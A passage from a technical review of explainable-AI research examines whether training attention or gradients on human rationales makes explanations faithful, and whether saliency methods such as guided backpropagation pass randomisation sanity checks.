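On HateXplain, the supervised head reached an IoU F1 of 0.539, compared with 0.130 for the ordinary BERT attention that Mathew and colleagues tested. The same head scored 0.019 before supervision, so the training clearly changed which words it attended to. On AUPRC, which needs no cut-off between selected and unselected words, the supervised head scored 0.753, slightly below ordinary BERT attention at 0.778. Part of its advantage in IoU F1 may therefore come from how many words each paper selected.

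Eilertsen and colleagues describe the resulting explanations as "more faithful and human-aligned". Compared with ordinary BERT attention, they score better on sufficiency (−0.013 against 0.057, where lower is better) but worse on comprehensiveness (0.417 against 0.447, where higher is better). The two networks were also trained by different researchers, and the attention comes from a different layer in each.

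A better test would compare the same head at different strengths of supervision. The supplement lists agreement, accuracy and fairness at eleven strengths, from zero to 100, but not faithfulness. The paper therefore doesn't show whether faithfulness rose or fell as the head came to match people more closely.

The Portuguese results are mixed in the same way. The supervised head had better sufficiency than LIME did on a network of the same type (−0.036 against 0.024), but about half the comprehensiveness (0.454 against 0.909).

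Supervising one head leaves the other 143 free to take information from any word. Each layer also carries forward the vectors from the layer below, which gives information a path around the supervised head. In each of the three layers after that head, the marker can again collect information from the whole text. A network could rely on the name of an ethnic group through these routes while the supervised head highlighted the words annotators had marked.

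Eilertsen and colleagues got nearly the same result whichever of the layer's twelve heads they supervised (IoU F1 between 0.528 and 0.551), and classification performance stayed fairly stable at every strength of supervision. They present this as evidence of robustness. But if a developer can direct a head's attention to almost any target without affecting accuracy, the predictions may not depend much on that head's attention. This is only a suspicion, since a network can keep the same accuracy while changing how it reaches its predictions.

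In one of Eilertsen and colleagues' examples, a friendly post contained a reclaimed slur, and the network correctly labelled the post as normal. The supervised head put 99% of its attention on the slur. They offer this as a sign that the head picks out relevant language, but a slur on its own is a poor reason to call a post normal. The friendly context must have influenced the prediction, either through other heads or because earlier layers had already mixed it into the slur's vector, and a moderator looking at the highlight would not see that influence.

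Another example suggests that the training can also affect predictions. Annotators labelled a post comparing refugees to diseased animals as hate speech. The unsupervised network gave that label a probability of 7% and the supervised network gave it 39%, although both chose "offensive". A difference on a single post could be ordinary variation between training runs.

### Which people should attention match?

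HateXplain's annotators often disagreed about which words mattered. *Disagreeing Rationales* reports their agreement as 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The researchers retrained Supervised Rational Attention on different versions of the rationales, including one with every word that any annotator had marked.

On the English posts, this broader target lowered token F1 from 0.651 to 0.612 but slightly improved both faithfulness scores. Comprehensiveness rose from 0.417 to 0.428, and sufficiency fell from −0.013 to −0.031. On the Portuguese posts, the same change made every score worse, with comprehensiveness falling from 0.454 to 0.259 and sufficiency rising from −0.036 to 0.080. Changing whose rationales are used can evidently affect faithfulness, but not in a consistent direction.

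The paper also reports correlations across about ten training set-ups on each dataset, using versions of the faithfulness tests that fade words in proportion to their attention instead of deleting them. On the English data, set-ups with higher AUPRC tended to have lower comprehensiveness (a correlation of −0.28) and worse sufficiency (0.57). On the Portuguese data, both correlations were close to zero. The English figures are among the few that suggest greater agreement with human rationales reduces faithfulness, but they are weak evidence because the set-ups combine two training methods and ten points can easily produce correlations of this size by chance.

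### When attention training improved faithfulness

The best results come from Zhong and colleagues, who trained a recurrent network to identify how one person or thing in a sentence relates to another. They masked each word in turn to find the one whose removal reduced the network's confidence most. They then counted how many words a reader would have to check, in descending order of attention weight, before reaching that word.

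In a collection of sentences about who or what benefits or harms whom, training attention on human rationales reduced the average number of words the reader needed to check from 8.5 to 2.0 when the prediction was correct, and from 8.7 to 2.7 when it was wrong. Just 100 rationales produced most of this improvement. In the sentence "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare and is too expensive", attention moved from "Medicare" to "hurt". The network's accuracy in classifying effects as good or bad also rose, from 80.4% to 88.7%.

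The same method failed on a second collection, which covers opinions and attitudes in news text. Across about 700 comparisons, people preferred the trained attention 34.7% of the time and the untrained attention 18.0%, and the rest were ties. But a reader following the trained weights would have to check 17 words to find the most influential one, which is worse than checking in random order. Training made attention more convincing without making it faithful. This does not show that training made it less faithful, because the untrained attention might have done just as badly.

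Zhong and colleagues suspect that the length of the rationales explains the difference. The rationales average fewer than two words in the first collection and more than four in the second. One marked phrase is "dissatisfaction over", in which "over" is of little use to a network. When people mark only the word that settles the answer, a network that has learned the task is likely to use that word too, so attention that matches the human rationale also matches what the network uses. But the collections also differ in other ways. Accuracy on the second reached only 68.7%, so that network may have relied more often on words that nobody would mark.

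Higher accuracy is one sign that attention training has changed how a network makes predictions, but the training doesn't always raise accuracy. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* tested an attention penalty on four networks and fourteen versions of text-classification tasks. On average, the penalty improved performance in six to eight of the fourteen, depending on the network. The largest gain was a 14% rise in BERT's F1 score for recognising arguments on topics it hadn't seen in training. According to the paper, a rationale may fail to help because the network already uses similar cues, or because it draws the network away from shortcuts that had been raising its score.

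Network design also matters. Nguyen and colleagues trained recurrent networks on hate speech, restaurant reviews and pairs of sentences. Supervision raised AUPRC on all three, although it reduced classification performance on the sentence pairs. Attention was less plausible with three or five recurrent layers than with one, whichever training method they used. Additional layers mix more of the sentence into each word's vector, which makes the vectors harder to tell apart. This mixing would also make a word's weight a poorer guide to that word's influence, but Nguyen and colleagues did not measure faithfulness.

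They also tried replacing the human rationales with a simple rule that gave weight to nouns, verbs and adjectives, and for the reviews counted how often annotators had marked each word elsewhere. On the restaurant reviews, this produced more plausible attention than direct human supervision did. The rule used no information about how the network reached its predictions, so attention can come to agree much more with human rationales without such information.

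### Training an explainer for a frozen classifier

In all these experiments, the classifier could change along with its attention. In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) instead freezes a trained BERT classifier and trains a small separate network, ExpNet, to predict which words people would mark. For each word, ExpNet receives 24 attention weights from BERT's last layer. It learned from two tasks at a time and then explained a classifier for a third.

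ExpNet agreed with human rationales better than twelve established explainers did on all three tasks. On hate speech, its token F1 was 0.473, compared with 0.396 for the best of the others. Its score of 0.468 on judging whether sentences are grammatical is less impressive, because marking words at random scored 0.387, which was already higher than all twelve explainers. For two of the tasks, Mihaila trained ExpNet on rationales produced by a language model and tested it against human annotations.

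Mihaila reports no faithfulness scores. He argues that deletion tests are unreliable because they give the classifier unnatural text, and that agreement with people is a "more principled" measure for high-stakes uses. The objection is reasonable, but deletion tests are meant to measure whether the classifier relied on the words an explanation highlights, and agreement with people doesn't measure that. BERT was frozen, so ExpNet's higher agreement scores reflect only a change in the explanations.

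ExpNet's highlights might still be more faithful than those of other explainers, since they come from the classifier's own attention, but its training doesn't reward faithfulness. The training also used only texts that BERT had classified correctly. When BERT makes a mistake, ExpNet applies patterns it learned from correct predictions, and may highlight the words a person would have used instead of the words that caused the error. Mihaila acknowledges that ExpNet's outputs are "explanations aligned with annotator reasoning patterns" and should not count as ground truth.

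## Does it help to change the model's reasoning instead of its explanation?

An attention penalty acts on only one part of a network, so the prediction can still use information that passes through other parts. Other methods use human reasons to change how the output responds to the input itself. If these methods work, an accurate explanation becomes more plausible because the model relies on better evidence. Resck and colleagues use this argument to defend pursuing plausibility.

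### Penalising sensitivity to the wrong inputs

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, start with a mask $A$, in which $A_{nd}$ is 1 if part $d$ of example $n$ should not affect the label and 0 otherwise. Leaving out an ordinary penalty on large weights, their loss is:

$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda \sum_{n,d} \left( A_{nd}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk} \right)^2$$

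Here $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the probability the network gives to class $k$. The derivative measures how much the network's log probabilities would change if that part of the input changed slightly, so the penalty grows when the network is sensitive to something inside the mask. Ross and colleagues don't reward sensitivity to the relevant parts, because a confident network can legitimately have small gradients there and nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

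They tested the method on images of handwritten digits, with a small grey square added to a corner of each. In the training images the shade of the square revealed the digit, and in the test images the shade was random. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. With the squares masked, test accuracy rose to about the 96% that the same network reaches on unaltered digits. This is good evidence that the network's reasoning changed, because test accuracy doesn't depend on any explanation, and a network that still relied on the square would have kept making mistakes.

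The penalty doesn't guarantee that a network will ignore the square. It controls the slope of the output at the training examples, and a slope of zero means only that a tiny change would have no effect. The training squares came in ten shades, one per digit, so a network could read the digit from the square without penalty if its output were flat around each shade and jumped between them. The test accuracy shows that the trained network did not learn to do this.

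The mask also has to cover the right inputs. If a developer masks a defendant's postcode but not the name of the local court, the model can get much of the same information from the court. When nobody knows what to mask, Ross and colleagues train a series of networks, each penalised for using whatever the earlier ones relied on most, and let an expert choose among them. On the digits, the second network in the series already ignored the squares well enough to recover normal accuracy.

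### Training on the words people marked

Instead of penalising gradients, Resck and colleagues show the classifier the marked words of a text on their own, along with a few random selections of words from the same text. Let $g_y$ be the score that the classifier gives to the correct label before it converts scores into probabilities, $R$ the marked words and $N_j$ the random selections. The contrastive rationale loss is:

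$$L_{\text{rationale}} = -\log \frac{e^{g_y(R)}}{e^{g_y(R)} + \sum_j e^{g_y(N_j)}}$$

If there are two random selections and all three fragments score the same, the loss is $\log 3$, or 1.10. If the marked words score 2 and each random selection scores 0.5, the loss falls to 0.37.

The full loss is $w_1 L_{\text{label}} + w_2 L_{\text{rationale}}$, where the weights add up to one. A search algorithm varies the weights and trains a classifier for each setting, 30 in the main experiment. The useful classifiers are those that no other beats on both accuracy and plausibility. Resck and colleagues chose one for each combination of model and dataset from plots of the test results, so their reported gains are probably a little too favourable.

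The table shows how each chosen classifier differs from one trained on labels alone. The datasets are HateXplain without its "offensive" category, film reviews, and tweets with a positive or negative tone. DistilBERT and BERT-Mini are smaller versions of BERT, and TF-IDF is a simple classifier based on word frequencies. Accuracy and AUPRC are in percentage points. The paper reverses the sign of sufficiency, but the table uses the original sign, so a negative change in sufficiency is an improvement.

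| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | AUPRC | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | DistilBERT | −0.80 | +1.11 | −0.25 | −0.03 |
| HateXplain | BERT-Mini | −0.84 | +2.46 | −0.40 | −0.05 |
| HateXplain | TF-IDF | −9.35 | +6.96 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Film reviews | DistilBERT | −0.28 | +0.50 | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| Film reviews | BERT-Mini | +0.28 | +0.39 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Film reviews | TF-IDF | +0.56 | +0.85 | 0.00 | +0.01 |
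| Tweets | DistilBERT | +0.09 | +1.32 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Tweets | BERT-Mini | +0.37 | +0.64 | −0.06 | +0.01 |
| Tweets | TF-IDF | +0.24 | +0.40 | −0.01 | −0.02 |

For DistilBERT on HateXplain, accuracy fell by 0.8 points from 84.8%, and AUPRC rose by 1.1 points. Many of the explanations already matched the annotators perfectly, and excluding those, AUPRC rose by 3.3 points. Sufficiency changed the most, improving by 0.25, while comprehensiveness worsened by 0.03.

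The sufficiency result is less impressive than it looks, because the training would improve sufficiency anyway. An ordinary classifier learns from whole texts and may be unsure about a few isolated words. This training also uses such fragments and raises the correct label's score on them. Suppose a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.90 on a whole post and 0.60 on the highlighted words alone. If the training raises the second probability to 0.85, sufficiency improves from 0.30 to 0.05, even if the classifier treats whole posts as it did before.

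Comprehensiveness doesn't benefit from training in this way, because the classifier is never trained on texts with the highlighted words removed. It fell in six of the nine comparisons. If the classifier had come to depend more on the highlighted words, removing them should usually have reduced its confidence more, which would have raised comprehensiveness.

Some of the gain in plausibility could also come from the incomplete texts that LIME relies on, because the contrastive loss changes how the classifier responds to them. Plausibility rose with SHAP too, another explainer that removes words in many combinations, but by a different amount. For one retrained version of BERT-Large on HateXplain, AUPRC rose by 2.5 points with LIME and by 8.8 with SHAP. The rise with both explainers suggests that the classifier did change, but neither figure measures how much it changed on complete posts.

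Resck and colleagues also tested their DistilBERT classifier on a separate collection of hateful tweets, where its accuracy rose by 0.47 points. Experiments on questions about images show why it is risky to treat better accuracy on unfamiliar data as a sign of better reasons, as is often done.

### Human cues and random cues

In visual question answering, a model answers a question about an image. Models often rely on the question alone, for example by saying that bananas are yellow when the ones in the picture are green. The VQA-CP dataset exposes this by making the common answers differ between training and testing. For example, the usual answer to questions about sport might be "tennis" in training and "volleyball" in the test.

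In *Taking a HINT*, Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) tried to make a model base its answers on the image. They used maps, covering about 6% of the data, from an earlier experiment in which people saw a blurred image and sharpened the regions they needed to answer a question about it. Their method, HINT, measures how strongly the correct answer's score responds to each image region, and penalises the model for every pair of regions it ranks in the opposite order to people.

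Accuracy on VQA-CP rose from 39.5% to 46.7%, but it stayed at 39.4% when the researchers applied the same ranking penalty to the model's attention weights. They attributed the difference to gradients better reflecting how much each region affects the answer. When they measured those effects by hiding regions one at a time, the effects had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradients but only 0.10 with attention. In a related test on image captions, people found the HINT model's explanations more reasonable in 49.9% of comparisons and the original model's in 33.1%.

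Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, added the missing control by retraining HINT with human maps, inverted maps that gave high importance to the regions people had ignored, and random maps. Accuracy was 48.2% with human maps, 48.0% with inverted maps and 48.1% with random maps, compared with 40.1% for the original model. Accuracy was also 48.1% when the random maps changed on every pass through the data. A similar method, Self-Critical Reasoning, scored between 49.1% and 49.2% under all four conditions. None of the differences between kinds of map was statistically significant.

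The improvement seems to have come from disrupting what the model had memorised. "No" was a more common answer than "yes" in training but less common in the test. HINT with human maps lowered training accuracy from 84.0% to 73.9%, and nearly all of its test gain came from yes-or-no questions, where accuracy rose from 41.1% to 65.2%. Shrestha and colleagues then tried a penalty that used no maps and pushed the score of every possible answer, right or wrong, towards zero. When they applied it to 1% of the training data, the model reached 48.9% overall accuracy in the test.

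Training on the human maps brought the model's sensitivities slightly closer to them. The rank correlation between the two was 0.10, compared with 0.01 for the original model and about 0.05 after training on random maps. But for 70% of the questions that HINT answered correctly, the region with the most influence was not among the three most relevant. Accuracy had risen for another reason, so the gain was not evidence that human cues had improved the model's reasoning. The study leaves open whether they can.

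Later evidence was more favourable to human cues. In *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) point out that the image features these models receive often lack the relevant information, so training a model to use the right region may not help. They found the methods much more effective once they corrected for this.

In *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) changed the model's training instead. They aligned its gradients with human maps of the relevant regions, and also trained it to answer correctly from those regions alone, to be uncertain when given only irrelevant regions, and to be insensitive to irrelevant regions in the full image. On computer-generated scenes with a shifted distribution of answers, accuracy rose from 36.8% to 43.8% with human maps but fell to 33.3% with random ones, so the information in the human maps mattered.

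Yet the explanations became less plausible. Their rank correlation with the human maps fell from 0.29 to 0.23, so a developer who chose between the two models by their agreement with those maps would have kept the less accurate one. Ying and colleagues also found that, among highly faithful explanations, the most plausible accompanied correct answers about 90% of the time and the least plausible about 12.5%. Among unfaithful explanations, plausibility had essentially no relationship with correctness.

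One of their controls is relevant to the sufficiency scores in the text experiments. When given only the relevant regions of an image, the original model answered 48.8% of questions correctly. Training on randomly chosen regions raised this to 73.6%, and training on the regions people had marked raised it to 76.9%. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on incomplete images, whichever parts were missing. Resck and colleagues' method may work the same way. Retraining their classifiers on random fragments of text with the correct labels would help test this.

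### Reasons or more examples?

Specialists who mark reasons could spend that time labelling more cases. In *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability*, Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared the two uses of time for a model that sorts pathology reports by where in the body a cancer began. They started with 87,252 reports and added either 96,679 short passages that specialists had marked as reasons or the same number of new reports.

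The basic model's accuracy rose from 88.5% to 88.8% with the passages and to 90.3% with the new reports. A more elaborate model went from 90.0% to 90.4% with the passages and to 90.8% with the new reports. The comparison is not perfectly even, because specialists marked reasons when they disagreed with an existing program's first suggestion, so the reports they marked may have been unusual.

Metzner and colleagues also trained models on reports with the marked passages deleted. The basic model reached 88.1%, almost the same as with complete reports, and the elaborate one again reached 90.0%. Models trained on the passages alone did much worse, at 80.1% and 78.0%. The passages made up only about 4% of a typical report, and the rest evidently contained enough evidence to identify the cancer site. A specialist would probably accept a marked passage as the explanation for a diagnosis, but a model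 could have reached the same diagnosis without it.

The researchers measured explainability by checking how many of the marked words received high attention. The overlap was highest after training on reports and passages together, although training on extra reports did about as well for one of the elaborate model's two attention mechanisms. Like other measures of agreement, the overlap doesn't establish that the model had begun to use the passages.

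### Checking that the reasoning changed

A simple check is to train with one explainer and measure with others. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) did this in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, using a classifier for sentences from film reviews. They penalised disagreement between human rationales and the attention in the network's top layer, then examined the network with explainers not used in training. They also tried a stricter version that forced close agreement between the rationales and attention rollout, which combines attention from every layer. The scores below measure agreement with the rationales, and 100 means that every word marked in the rationale ranks above every unmarked one. Input × gradient multiplies each input value by its gradient, and DecompX traces each word's contribution through the whole network.

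| Training | Top-layer attention | Attention rollout | Input × gradient | DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 57.5 |
| With top-layer attention penalty | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 57.8 |
| With strict rollout penalty | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 81.3 |

The ordinary penalty changed the explanations from the explainer it targeted but barely changed those from the other three. Anyone who looked only at top-layer attention would have concluded that the network had learned to use the marked words. The strict penalty on rollout changed the explanations from all four, which is much better evidence that the network's reasoning changed.

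That change lowered the classifier's F1 score from 94.4 to 91.1 on similar sentences and from 91.0 to 89.6 on full-length film reviews. The ordinary attention penalty had raised the score on full-length reviews from 91.0 to 93.1, with little sign that the classifier relied more on the marked words. As with HINT, accuracy on unfamiliar data improved for some other reason.

Several explainers can share the same error, so the most direct evidence comes from changing the input, as Ross and colleagues did with the grey squares. Swapping postcodes would test the reoffending model in the same way, provided the local court changed too. Running the same test on a second model, trained with random rationales, would show whether the human reasons caused any improvement. The explanation shown to the judge would still need its own faithfulness test.

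## Why were sharp saliency maps preferred, and what did testing them show?

Researchers who explain image classifiers often leave the classifier unchanged and choose among explainers. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) finds that in the 2010s they made this choice mainly by comparing saliency maps by eye. They kept proposing modifications that made the maps clearer and recommended the ones that looked better, so they were in effect selecting explainers by human approval, although nobody trained the explainers on ratings.

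### Cleaning up the gradient

The basic map of this period comes from *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). If $S_c$ is the classifier's score for class $c$, the map gives each pixel of the image $x$ its gradient:

$$E(x) = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}$$

In a gradient saliency map, a pixel is bright if changing it slightly would change the network's score a lot. These maps usually look noisy, with bright specks scattered over the object and the background. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced another method, DeconvNet, which traces activity inside the network back to the pixels. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) combined the two methods into **guided backpropagation** and reported "cleaner visualizations" than with DeconvNet.

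The true gradient, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation all send a signal backwards from the output to the pixels. They differ in what they do at each ReLU, a unit that passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Let $y$ be the ReLU's input when the network processed the image, and $R$ the signal that reaches it on the way back. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) compare the rules in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. The true gradient passes $R$ on if $y$ is positive, DeconvNet passes it on if $R$ is positive, and guided backpropagation requires both.

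| $y$ | $R$ | Gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient's condition follows from calculus, because a ReLU whose output is stuck at zero can't affect the score, but the extra condition in guided backpropagation has no such justification. A negative $R$ means more activity in that unit would lower the score for the class, so the method discards evidence against the class at every layer.

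### Why the outlines look like the photograph

Nie and colleagues showed mathematically why discarding negative signals produces a crisp picture. They began with a small convolutional network whose weights are all random. It slides $N$ filters over the image, and filter $w_i$ responds to a patch $p$ only if $w_i \cdot p$ is positive. An output weight $V_i$ then connects that response to the class score. Apart from a scaling factor, the patch's contribution to the saliency map is:

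$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i h(V_i)\, w_i\, \mathbb{1}[w_i \cdot p > 0] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}[h(V)] \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbb{1}[w \cdot p > 0]\big]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For the gradient, $h(V)$ is $V$, and for guided backpropagation it is $V$ when $V$ is positive and 0 otherwise.

The last factor averages only the filters that responded to the patch. Those filters all point partly in the patch's direction, and their other components average out, so the result looks like the patch. With the true gradient, positive and negative output weights cancel, so $\mathbb{E}[V]$ is zero and only noise remains. Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive weights, so a copy of each patch remains, and together the copies rebuild the image. This happens even though the network is untrained, and it happens for every class.

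In a trained network, the first layer's filters respond mainly to edges. Patches without edges drop out, later convolutional layers remove more, and the map shows the remaining outlines. Nie and colleagues call this partial image recovery. DeconvNet does much the same in networks with max-pooling, which keeps only the largest response in each small region.

The researchers tested the theory on VGG-16, a standard image classifier. For each of 10,000 photographs, they made saliency maps for two randomly chosen classes and measured the distance between the two maps. The two maps differed much more with the gradient method than with guided backpropagation or DeconvNet. The researchers also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the other two stayed almost the same.

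The paper describes guided backpropagation as unrelated to the network's decisions, which is a little too strong. With random weights, guided backpropagation reproduced even the fine detail of a cat photograph, while with trained weights it left out much of the background. The map therefore contains some information about what the convolutional layers filter out, but very little about why the network chose one label over another, which is usually what someone looking at the map wants to know.

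### Is the noise a defect?

*SmoothGrad* (2017) cleans a map by averaging. It adds random noise $g_i$ to the image $n$ times, makes a map of each copy, and takes the mean:

$$E_{\text{smooth}}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E(x + g_i)$$

As Chaszczewicz points out, the SmoothGrad paper acknowledged that there was no ground truth for scoring maps, and followed earlier work in judging them by inspection. The paper also suggested changing the network to get sharper maps in cases with "a premium on legibility". Adding noise to the images both during training and when making the map gave "the most visually coherent map" of the combinations it compared.

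Noise in a saliency map is a defect only if the specks misrepresent what the network depends on. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2019) lists the explanations that earlier researchers had proposed for the noise. The gradient might fluctuate meaninglessly between nearby images, or it might shrink to almost nothing for features that matter. The specks might also be accurate because the network does depend on scattered pixels, in which case cleaning the map would remove correct information.

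Kim and colleagues argue against this last possibility with an experiment. They replaced the top left corner of every training image in a small-image dataset with a square of random pixels, trained a network, and found that its gradient maps still had non-zero values in that corner. Because the corner has nothing to do with the label, they conclude that saliency maps can be untruthful.

The conclusion doesn't follow. The corner is irrelevant to the correct answer, but the network may still respond to it, and a gradient measures the network's response. Changing the random pixels and watching the score would show whether it does. More relevant evidence comes from another of their experiments, on 100 correctly classified images, where hiding internal features located on the object hurt the prediction more than hiding those on the background. This suggests that the background matters less, but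 not that its gradients are false.

Their solution, RectGrad, makes the rule of guided backpropagation stricter. The signal $R$ passes back through a unit with activation $a$ only when $a \cdot R > \tau$. Setting the threshold $\tau$ to zero gives guided backpropagation multiplied by the image. In their visual comparisons, Kim and colleagues set it so high that only the top 2% of units in each layer passed the signal on. They report that RectGrad's maps, unlike those of guided backpropagation, change when a slight alteration to the image changes the predicted class. But they judged maps partly by whether they highlighted the object and not the background, and an accurate map of a network that used the background would fail that standard.

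### Randomising the network and the labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test that doesn't require knowing what the correct map looks like. If a map explains what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map.

The parameter test used Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers replaced its learned weights with random ones in 17 stages, working from the output back towards the pixels. At each stage they compared the new map with the original. One measure was rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps rank the pixels in the same order of importance and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Another was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns.

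Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network was randomised. Grad-CAM weights each feature map in the last convolutional layer by its average gradient for the class, adds the weighted maps together and keeps the positive part, which gives a coarse patch of colour instead of an outline. Guided backpropagation maps barely changed, even when the whole network was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the coarse patch by the guided backpropagation map to add detail, failed in the same way.

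Adebayo and colleagues also tested a network that estimates children's ages from X-rays of their bones. Guided backpropagation gave virtually indistinguishable maps for the trained network and for one with random weights. A doctor who found the trained network's map convincing would have found the other map just as convincing, even though the random network could not estimate age.

**Integrated gradients** gave a mixed result. This method averages the gradient along a path from a blank image $b$ to the real one, and multiplies by the difference between them. If $g_i$ is the gradient at pixel $i$, that pixel's score is:

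$$(x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 g_i\big(b + t\,(x - b)\big)\, dt$$

In the map of a photograph of a bird, the bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation. The rank correlation stayed high when the researchers ignored the signs of the scores, but when they included the signs, it fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. The multiplication explains both results. Suppose the blank image is black, three pixels have brightness 0, 0.2 and 0.9, and the average gradient at each is either +1 or −1 at random. The scores always have sizes 0, 0.2 and 0.9, so the picture remains, but the signs that separate evidence for the class from evidence against it are random. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) confirmed in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* that multiplying by the input carries the input's patterns into the map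 whatever the network's parameters. They also warn that conclusions from images don't transfer directly to text.

For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of small images of handwritten digits and clothing, then trained networks until they got more than 95% of the training images right. The networks could only memorise the labels, so they did no better than chance on new images. Their gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps differed substantially from those of networks trained on the correct labels. Guided backpropagation maps differed somewhat, but still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. Integrated gradients maps again kept the digit's shape.

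Finally, they compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier. The output looked strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants. Someone who knows that the photograph shows a bird will see a bird's outline as the reason for the label "bird", whether the outline came from the classifier or from the photograph.

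### Do the tasks confound the test?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, accept that an explainer should depend on the model, but argue that an explainer can fail the parameter test even when it describes the model correctly. In an image of a handwritten digit, a random network may still respond to the digit more than to the empty background. Accurate maps of the random and trained networks would then match, because both would highlight the digit. ImageNet photographs, with one object in the centre, could cause the same problem.

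They therefore treat the task as a confounder, a common cause that affects both the trained model and the images used to test it. Let $S(x; M_t)$ be the map for a network trained on task $t$, and $S(x; M')$ the map for a random network. The effect of the model on the map is then an average over tasks:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\, \Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Adebayo and colleagues tested only natural tasks, for which the maps of trained and random networks may differ little. Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks that should make the difference large. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to images of digits, and trained one network to recognise the addition and another to recognise the digit. In another, they combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted whichever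 object the network needed, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network.

This is good evidence that guided backpropagation can respond to training, although it consists of example maps compared by eye. It doesn't contradict the findings of Nie and colleagues. Guided backpropagation shows what the convolutional layers let through, and a network trained to ignore baboons may learn to filter them out in those layers. Nie and colleagues kept one network and changed the class, and the guided backpropagation maps hardly changed. Photographs with a single object can't explain this result, because the gradient maps of the same photographs did change.

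### Noise scores well

The parameter test has a further problem, because it rewards a low similarity between maps. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that random noise achieves this easily. One factor in SSIM compares patches $A$ and $B$ of two maps through their variances and covariance, where $C$ is a small constant:

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

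If both variances are 1 and the covariance $\sigma_{AB}$ is 0.5, this factor is about 0.5. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is nearly zero. An explainer that ignored the network and drew random dots would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep networks behave much like noise, so gradient maps may do well on the test partly because of the specks that other researchers were trying to remove.

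Binder and colleagues also argue that an accurate map should partly survive when only the upper layers are random. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't either, and the lake should stay dark in the map. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay influential. Suppose one group of units is at least ten times as active as another of the same size. When the strong group raises the activity of a randomly weighted unit, there is at most about a 3% chance that the weak group raises it by more than the strong group does. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around the randomised layers. These arguments justify some similarity in the early stages of the parameter test, but not in the X-ray example, where every layer was random.

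A faithfulness test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs replaced the patches that each method ranked highest with blurred copies and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the gradient, integrated gradients, and the gradient multiplied by the input. This was the study's most awkward finding for critics of guided backpropagation.

Blurring may favour it, however, because blurring removes edges and texture, and a method that highlights edges will tend to pick the patches that change most. An edge detector uses no information about the network, so running one through the same test would show how much of the advantage depends on such information. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, notes that such tests are sensitive to the size of the altered regions and to what replaces them.

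In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the parameter test in two ways. The first randomises the network from the bottom up and averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing. This made gradient maps look much less sensitive to the network but hardly affected guided backpropagation, so noise had indeed made gradient maps look more sensitive in the original test. The largest gap between methods shrank only slightly, from 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16.

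The second version doesn't compare maps directly. It measures how much more disordered the map becomes once the whole network is random, where $\xi$ is the entropy of the map's scores before ($e$) and after ($\hat{e}$):

$$\frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad on this measure, the reverse of the original result. But random maps did not always come last, which casts doubt on it as a measure of faithfulness. Hedström and colleagues also scored the reliability of the tests, with 1 as perfect. The entropy version scored between 0.55 and 0.74, and the original between 0.52 and 0.69.

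### What survives

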